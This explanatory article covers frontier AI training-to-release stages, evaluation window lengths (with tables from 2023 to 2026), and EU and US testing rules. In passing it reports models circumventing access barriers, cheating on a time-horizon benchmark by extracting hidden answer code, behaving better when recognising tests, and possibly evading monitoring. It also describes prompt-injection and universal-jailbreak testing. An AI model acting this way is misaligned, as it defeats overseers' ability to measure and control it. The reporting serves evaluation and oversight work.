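# Development schedules for frontier AI models and the time left for safety evaluation

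## How a frontier model moves from training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before they put a new one to use, they run safety evaluations, which test what dangerous things the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The tests take from a few days to several months. Developers mostly decide how long to allow, and competitors, laws and accidents lengthen or shorten that time. Developers test at several points, and each test informs a different decision, so the effect of a shorter schedule on safety depends on which tests get less time.

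OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a convenient model to follow from start to finish because OpenAI published a good deal about the weeks before its release. It is no longer the newest of its line, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* already discusses GPT-6.2 Astra.

### From pretraining to monitoring

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-6 Astra, partly to reduce personal information, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI described Astra's training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the computing.

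During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test long before training ends. If a result is worrying, the developer can still change the training data or the rest of the run. Passing these tests is only limited evidence that the finished model will be safe, because it will be more capable than the checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI uses this stage to teach its models to reason at length before they answer, and for part of their safety training. Many of the tasks involve tools, so the model is already running code and taking actions while it trains. Test results at this stage can lead developers to change the grading, change how the training environment is isolated, or stop the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases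 for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The developer's staff and systems then start to use the model. This internal deployment may come before a public release or happen without one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use their most capable models this way to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. The model that staff use can also differ from the public product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the differences as configuration, privileged access and high-stakes applications. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI staff can connect a model to the wider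 internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure.

OpenAI required a version of Astra to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends, before staff could use it. Its use was then restricted for a period before it became more widely available as a coding agent. Evaluations that start after internal deployment come too late to inform the decision to allow a model onto the company's own systems, even if public release is still months off.

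External evaluators usually get involved later. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, and Gray Swan, a company that tests resistance to attack, both examined Astra. The evaluation window is the calendar time between an evaluator's first access and the decision that its results should inform. Results in this period can change the safeguards, the release date and who gets access. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the decision. The window therefore has to be long enough to find flaws, fix them and test again. If an evaluator reports a serious flaw on the last day, the developer has to either postpone the release or ship with the flaw.

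Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a developer may keep training a model while evaluators test it. After several weeks, the tested checkpoint may differ too much from the version that users receive. Longer testing helps only if someone freezes the model or repeats the important tests on the final version.

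The developer decides whether and how to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options for release. OpenAI opened Astra first to a limited set of organisations, which is a form of staged release. In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and can stop between them.

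After release, monitoring replaces testing. OpenAI runs classifiers, smaller programs that check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools and can halt a task that looks unauthorised. The company may respond to what it learns by tightening a safeguard, withdrawing access or training the next model differently. For a few hazards, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring. It judges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that monitoring catches influence campaigns and similar manipulation better than any test before release. But monitoring cannot undo harm, and it gives little control over a model once the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download.

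### Three kinds of safety evaluation

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested Astra for hacking ability. Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second set of tasks from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system that had been hardened against attack. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its framework. As a result, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

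A ready-made benchmark can finish in hours or days, while expert evaluation takes weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI judged on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and confirmed it 25 days later, on 1 September, though its staff were also strengthening safeguards during that time.

Behaviour evaluations measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In one of the Astra tests, the model meets a barrier partway through an office task, such as an error message denying it access, and should respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra had finished training, so the result is some evidence that good conduct carries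 over to situations outside the training set. The company also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra in place of the older model, and counted roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct. It treats that figure mainly as a guide to internal risk, because its engineers' work differs from what customers do.

Running a finished test of this kind is mostly automated and probably takes days at most. A new suite is more likely to take weeks, because people have to write believable scenarios and read the flagged cases. Old scenarios also become less useful over time, as evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better because of it.

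Safeguard evaluations check whether the protections hold against deliberate attacks. Gray Swan tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read and obey. The test drew on 1,810 attacks. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeded was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

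Such figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has about a 14% chance of failing at least once in 15 tries, and about a 63% chance in 100. The formula ignores the fact that real attackers learn from their failures. Repeating known attacks is quick, but the search for new ones has no natural end, and a developer stops when it runs out of time or patience. Before launching GPT-4o, an earlier model, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) access to successive snapshots over several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

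### Elicitation, and what fits into a week

A model can score low on a capability test because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators wrote poor prompts, gave it the wrong tools or got refusals that it was trained to give. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Evaluators may ask for a "helpful-only" version, a checkpoint without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do.

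Nobody can be sure that elicitation is complete, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round as a lower bound on what a model might do in the world. The company also screens its models with quick automated tests, some of which it considers able to show that a model has not reached a dangerous threshold, and uses slower expert and third-party work to check the findings. These two positions are slightly in tension, because a screening test can rule out an ability only if the elicitation behind it was good, or if the model falls so far short that better elicitation would not close the gap. OpenAI says that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, which is part of the reason it relies on quick tests.

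Elicitation also suffers most when the evaluation window is short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe how, in one to three weeks, evaluators can apply basic prompting, public benchmarks and existing attack methods, and often find only the obvious problems. With 20 business days or more, they can design tests for the particular model, debug them, and repeat runs until the results are statistically reliable. The comparison assumes constant staffing, so that more days mean more expert hours.

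The same amount of evaluation work can be spread over different lengths of time. Ten people working for four days and two people working for 20 days both supply 40 person-days. The larger team can cover more subjects at once, but the smaller one has more days in which to use one result to choose the next test, and much of elicitation proceeds this way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an arrangement at the generous end that allows both. Six staff of Apollo Research, an evaluation group, are to work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 24 person-months in total, with access to checkpoints and training data.

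Computing power also limits testing. If the developer caps how many requests an evaluator may send, the testing window can close before there are enough runs for a reliable estimate. Better access can partly make up for this, because evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can estimate some behaviour directly instead of sampling thousands of answers. Safety work also competes with other uses of the same chips. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's monitoring of training and evaluations adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A window's length in days is therefore a rough measure of how much testing took place, and a poor one when staff and computing are unknown.

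### Prototype-first and gate-first development

Engineers have two broad ways of dealing with faults they cannot foresee. In prototype-first development, they build and use early versions quickly and correct faults as they appear. In gate-first development, they require specified evidence of safety before a system moves to the next stage.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a gate that keeps a model at the High level from users until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level needs such safeguards during development too. The most demanding form of gate is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI aspires to make safety cases for its training runs but concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*,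 published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Yet OpenAI's *Safety at every step* also describes learning from real-world use, after initial testing, as part of how the company makes models safe. Astra had to pass a gate before staff could use it, and their experience during this internal deployment then shaped the safeguards for the public version, including the monitoring system.

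Other developers also mix the approaches. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, compares three companies' policies and finds both conditions for halting development or deployment and evaluations that continue after release. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic assess models both before and after launch. Companies differ mainly in where they put their gates, how much evidence they require at each one, and how many people an early version can reach before the next gate.

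### The trade-off

Suppose that a finished model could go out today and the developer is deciding whether to test for *t* more days. The expected cost has three parts:

*C(t) = D(t) + U(t) + R(t)*

*D* is the loss from delaying release. It includes the developer's lost revenue and lost ground to competitors, and the benefits that users go without, such as defenders finding security flaws with Astra's help. *U* is the expected harm after release from hazards that testing missed or the developer failed to fix. It should fall as testing goes on, usually by less with each extra week. *R* is the expected harm while the developer is still building, using and testing the model. Another day of testing is worthwhile when it lowers *U* by more than it raises *D* and *R* together.

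People tend to leave out *R* because in many industries a product that is still being tested endangers few outsiders. A capable AI model, however, can act on computer systems outside its test environment. OpenAI distinguishes two routes to severe cyber harm, people misusing a model and a model taking unauthorised actions by itself, and notes in *Path to Astra* that the second applies during internal development as much as after release. Someone could also steal a checkpoint. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* quotes the company as writing that, as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow".

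*R* depends more on what the model does during the extra days than on the number of days. An encrypted checkpoint that nobody runs adds very little to *R*, while a model that works all day on the company's code with network access and broad permissions adds a good deal. If a developer postpones the public launch but its staff keep using the model, it lowers the risk from public release but not the risk from internal use. Capability tests also add to *R*, because evaluators often turn off safeguards and give the model tools to see what it can do.

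## How much time evaluators have been given

There is no complete public record of how long evaluators have had to test models. Developers state the length in only some system cards, evaluators sometimes include dates in their reports, and journalists have published a few figures from anonymous sources. The two best-known figures, six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and a few days for its o3 in 2025, come from the press. Comparing them probably overstates how much testing time has shrunk, because they describe different testers doing different work.

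### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure on the safety team to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The tests were the first major use of a new protocol under the company's Preparedness Framework.

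A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that evaluators had one week. He said this was long enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

The team had only a week to test GPT-4o, but it had prepared beforehand. In April, the team member and company leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. The team then rehearsed, and it had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such preparation can fit a lot of testing into seven days, and the fallback meant that a bad result would not necessarily delay the launch. But neither helps much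 with the work that follows a test, and the team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass the safety tests, and the Post did not report any danger that the tests had missed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, OpenAI also delayed the voice feature until the autumn while safety tests continued.

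The single week covers only the preparedness tests. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen calculates from the system card that outside red teaming began about two and a half months before launch. The testing time for the same model could therefore be listed as one week or about ten, depending on which tests are counted.

### A few days for o3

The Financial Times published a similar account in April 2025, when OpenAI was about to release o3, a model trained to reason at length. Eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Some had less than a week. One current tester called the change reckless and said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less", as quoted in City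 AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The complaints also concerned how the models were tested. OpenAI had earlier promised to test for misuse by training models further on specialized data, such as biological data, to see what a determined user could bring out. This takes custom datasets and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the Financial Times's finding that OpenAI had done this only for older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected to testing checkpoints instead of the model users would get.

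OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no common standard required fine-tuning. It also said automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

METR, an outside evaluator, said something similar under its own name. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as writing that it tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, "in a relatively short time" and with simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and that it expected higher scores with more elicitation. OpenAI said METR's work lasted 15 days and METR said three weeks, both longer than the "days" in the headlines.

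The six-month figure for GPT-4 is just as imprecise. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before release, and did not state in the system card how long any of them had access. This was also an early effort at such testing, so the testers probably had to invent many of their methods as they went. But TechBriefly also relays that some concerns about GPT-4 emerged only after two months of testing. If that is right, testers with only a few days would have missed them unless they already knew what to look for.

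### Windows on record, 2023 to 2026

Most of the rows below come from miclchen's collection, which an AI model researched and a person spot-checked, so individual figures may be wrong even where the collection quotes a system card. The row for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from Charnock and colleagues. The last row comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is UK AISI's American counterpart.

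| Model and release | Who tested | Version | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI and outside experts | Not stated | About six months | Press report, City AM |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | Model intended for launch | One week | Unnamed people, one speaking for OpenAI, Sun Journal |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | Successive snapshots | About 2.5 months before launch | System card, via miclchen |
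| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | Not stated | 6 days | METR's report, via miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | About a week for most of the work | METR's report, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days or three weeks | System card and METR's report, via miclchen |
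| o3, April 2025 | Other testers | Near-final, according to OpenAI | Days, for some under a week | Unnamed people, City AM |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | Not stated | About a week | System card, via Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Checkpoints from 10 July | Three weeks | METR's report, via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Early snapshot for UK AISI | Under a week | System card, via Charnock and colleagues |
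| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Early checkpoint, then the final one | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | Not stated | 8 days; one week | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | Not stated | 3 working days; one week | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints | Under 12 days, no formal assessment | System card, via miclchen |
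| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days | System card, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Not stated | METR's summary |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | No access before release | Unnamed people, Ticong |

METR's access to GPT-5 is the longest period of known length here for an outside evaluator of dangerous capabilities. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, and shared its preliminary results after 16 business days. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have allowed more than that, though they were presumably not counting long red-teaming campaigns like the one for GPT-4o.

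This record contains little about Google DeepMind. The company wrote that outside groups tested a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024.

### What evaluators leave out

Apollo Research declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that it could not give a useful answer in the time available. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected that the experiments it wanted to run would take a significant amount of time to develop.

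Charnock and colleagues expect new experiments to be the first thing dropped when time is short, since one to three weeks is enough mainly for tests that evaluators already have. They see some value in these short evaluations, which fit a release schedule, occupy few of the developer's staff and can give some confidence that a model falls below a danger threshold. But they warn that confidence in the results will be low. Longer testing can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators have time to repeat a surprising result before they report a danger.

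Extra time and better access each make the other more useful. Evaluators can make little use of a developer's training details and internal results if they receive them on Monday and must answer by Friday. Methods that work on a model's internals or train it further take longer still, and Charnock and colleagues would allow more than 20 business days for the most experimental of them. More time can't always make up for limited access, or better access for limited time. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, is very hard to find from a model's outputs alone. These claims are plausible, but they are based on published literature and talks with experts, not on a trial that gave similar teams different amounts of time.

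METR had two weeks of access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, but its log of the work shows that this produced at most a week of measurements it could fully use. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. It sent OpenAI questions about the model's training and use, and had answers to the most critical ones by 10 November. On 11 November it learned that the 7 November checkpoint was the final one. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November. Apart from some results on the early checkpoint, everything in the report dates from after the warning.

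METR could not finish a like-for-like comparison between its own scaffold and OpenAI's, though it attributed this to infrastructure problems. It examined the model's visible reasoning in 81 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, and hopes to cover all its main tests in future. It did not assess alignment. METR nonetheless concluded that the model posed low risk in the two areas it examined, automated AI research and models that replicate outside human control. It had studied GPT-5 three months earlier, and the new model looked like a small advance, in line with the existing trend. Short evaluation windows are easiest to defend when the advance is small, but evaluators have to judge that it is small before they have finished testing. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances about training, which it did not independently verify.

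Evaluators sometimes find a serious flaw quickly but cannot properly test the fix before release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across a range of requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration before release. Transformer does not explain why, so the obstacle may have been lack of access rather than lack of time. In either case, the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the fix worked.

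Another week or two would not close every gap. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded those runs. METR considers none of these figures robust. A better estimate would require long tasks that are harder to cheat on, and writing those probably takes longer than any window in the table. METR also worries that later models might learn to evade a developer's monitoring. It thinks ordinary testing before release cannot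 settle whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The pace of releases

Frontier developers now release models so often that a four-week evaluation window takes up much of the time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol about two months later, and GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks after that. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. An evaluator who wanted 20 business days before each of the September releases would have needed to start testing Opus 5.5 around 25 August, a week before Fable 5.1 came out, so the same people would have been testing both models at once.

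Delays matter more at this pace. If a model has about two months before its successor arrives, a four-week delay uses nearly half that time, and competitors' releases can further shorten its time as a leading model. Evaluation windows don't have to shrink at the same rate, because evaluators can start on a checkpoint while training continues, and many old results still apply when each new model is only a little more capable than the last. The work that is hard to shorten, such as checking that a repaired safeguard holds, has to wait for the final version.

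### Whether windows have grown or shrunk

It is unclear whether evaluators in late 2026 get more time than they did in 2025. Comparisons are most useful within a single evaluator, since each does roughly similar work from one model to the next. METR had about a week for GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three weeks for GPT-5, after which its windows shortened to two weeks. UK AISI had under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. The windows that can be dated to early 2026 look no longer than those of 2025, and UK AISI's look shorter, but these figures cover only a handful of models from two companies.

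There is less evidence after April. METR does not say how long it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, also from METR, gives a dated list of its model evaluations up to Claude Opus 5.5, but no durations. Outside testing did continue. Anthropic cites METR's tests of Mythos 5 and had UK AISI test Opus 5 on a simulated network. The refusal over Mythos 5.1 would be the clearest sign that evaluators were being given less time, but it concerns one evaluator and one model, and the account comes from unnamed people. UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, and Ticong found no explanation for the difference.

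The testing windows that become public are also a selective sample. Many models went through outside testing whose length nobody has published. Sometimes the only description is vague, such as the "limited period" that the American and British government institutes mention in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. A developer has more reason to advertise a long window than a short one, and evaluators depend on developers for access and often work under confidentiality agreements. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on private information. The length of in-house testing is even harder to establish, because much of it runs alongside training and has no clear start date.

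The amount of effort during an evaluation window also varies. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, while Microsoft had more than 70 experts attacking versions of GPT-5 for several weeks. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), but they were mostly trying the model on real work rather than looking for dangerous abilities.

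Some evaluators now also spend longer periods inside a company on work that isn't tied to a particular release. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo plans to spend four months inside OpenAI. Such arrangements could give evaluators far more time overall, even if the window before each release stayed at a week.

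## Time for testing in laws, orders and company policies

Few laws or government orders specify how long a frontier model must be tested before release. The European Union's code of practice gives 20 business days (four weeks) as an example of enough time. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and a bill introduced that November would require a review of about the same length. The three periods are similar, but the European figure is a minimum for evaluators, the order's is a maximum for the government, and the bill's is a deadline after which the developer may go ahead.

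| Rule | How long | When the clock starts | Who can stop a release | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Adequate time, for example 20 business days or more | No fixed start, but the assessment must end before the model goes on the market | The developer, using its own criteria | No provision |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Counts back from the planned release to trusted partners | Only the developer | No provision |
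| American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026 | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Before a first release, or before release of a substantially modified model | In general the National Security Agency, through its recommendations | The developer may release |

### Twenty business days in the European code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

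Signatories to the Code promise evaluators enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is, but the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most cases. A company that allows less can argue that its case is an exception, and 20 days might be too few for an untried method. The standard applies to both the company's own evaluators and outside ones. The Code also has separate provisions for adequate staff, computing power and access.

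It is not obvious how to count the days. METR's 20 business days with GPT-5 included four after it had shared its preliminary results. The Code includes analysis in the time that evaluators need, so those four days could reasonably count if METR was still working on its results. But if OpenAI had already made its decision, they were of little use to the company.

A signatory must bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. Among other requirements, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Most new frontier models would presumably not qualify. The second covers a company that looked early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public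 call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that advertises first and then allows the suggested testing time therefore needs about eight weeks. That is most of the gap between OpenAI's recent releases, so in practice the developer would have to find its evaluators before the model was ready.

The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. It writes the criteria in advance and has to leave a safety margin, partly because its tests may have missed some of what the model can do. If the risk is too high, it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The Code sets no limit on how long that may take.

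A company must send the European AI Office a report on a model by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim report. The interim report must justify the release and describe any important changes in the wider risks, but it can leave out the detailed test results. The Office may therefore first see those results three weeks after the public starts using the model. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a company does not need the Commission's approval to release one.

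After release, a company must update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. If the company deliberately changes a model on the market in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. At the current pace, a model may well have a successor before its first six-month update is due, so assessments of new models and major changes probably matter more than the scheduled updates.

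Testing time is less protected when a company uses a model internally. Samwald and colleagues allow companies to proceed with development and use only if the risks are acceptable, but require the full assessment only before a model goes on the market. Until then, companies run lighter tests at points they choose, which need not meet the standard that includes the 20 days. A company can therefore use a model on its own code for months before it has to give outside evaluators time with it.

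Industry lobbyists had wanted the Code to require less. One submission on a draft objected that its demands for evaluators' time, computing and access went far beyond existing practice. Judging by the testing periods on record, this was true, but it does not show that existing practice was enough. The submission also objected that reviewing a company's safety framework every six months would give safety engineers redundant paperwork. The final Code calls for a review every 12 months, or sooner if a company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate.

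### Thirty days of voluntary access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies first build a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

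The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the public may get it later. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reports that in April Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could prepare for attacks before wider release. The government could keep testing between a partner release like this and the wider release if the developer allowed it.

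The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so a slow decision could use up time that the developer had set aside for testing. It also does not require a developer to wait for the results or act on them, so an alarming result on the 29th day would put pressure on the company but would not oblige it to postpone anything. The order expressly rules out using this part to create mandatory licensing or approval. The classified tests cover cyber capabilities, and the order does not call for similar tests concerning biological weapons or a model's tendency to act against instructions.

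An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing in late May but called it off, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, had lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to weaken the American lead over China. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

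The effect of the cut is hard to judge. Ninety days would leave time to find a flaw, wait for a repair and test again, which 30 days often would not. But the scheme is voluntary and both figures are upper limits, so a developer could have offered ten days under either text. The lower limit probably matters most as a signal of what the government expects, since a company that offers 30 days has now offered the maximum.

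Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, note that the order contains no penalties for staying out, but warn that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. They advise developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the arrangement "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that it is not really voluntary.

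The public may never learn how long these reviews last. The administration finished the detailed framework by early August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still confidential. The order does not require anyone to publish results or disclose that they took part. Evaluation windows are already hard to reconstruct from system cards, and a government review might not appear in them.

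### A compulsory review with a deadline

The American AI Security Act would turn the voluntary review into a condition of release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Gottheimer had announced it in September, when New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quoted him saying it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

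Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review once by another 30 days. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the developer could deploy anyway if the government did not complete the process in time.

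Under this last provision of the bill, the public bears the risk of a slow review, because a model that the agency did not have time to examine may be released as if it had passed. If releases had to wait for the agency to finish, an understaffed agency could delay a model for months, which would hurt the developer and its customers instead. The provision gives the government a strong reason to staff the reviews properly. It also gives an agency that is running out of time a reason to issue cautious recommendations based on weak evidence, because it could no longer influence the release after the deadline. Drug regulators have worked to deadlines for decades, and their record gives some idea of how reviewers behave as a deadline approaches.

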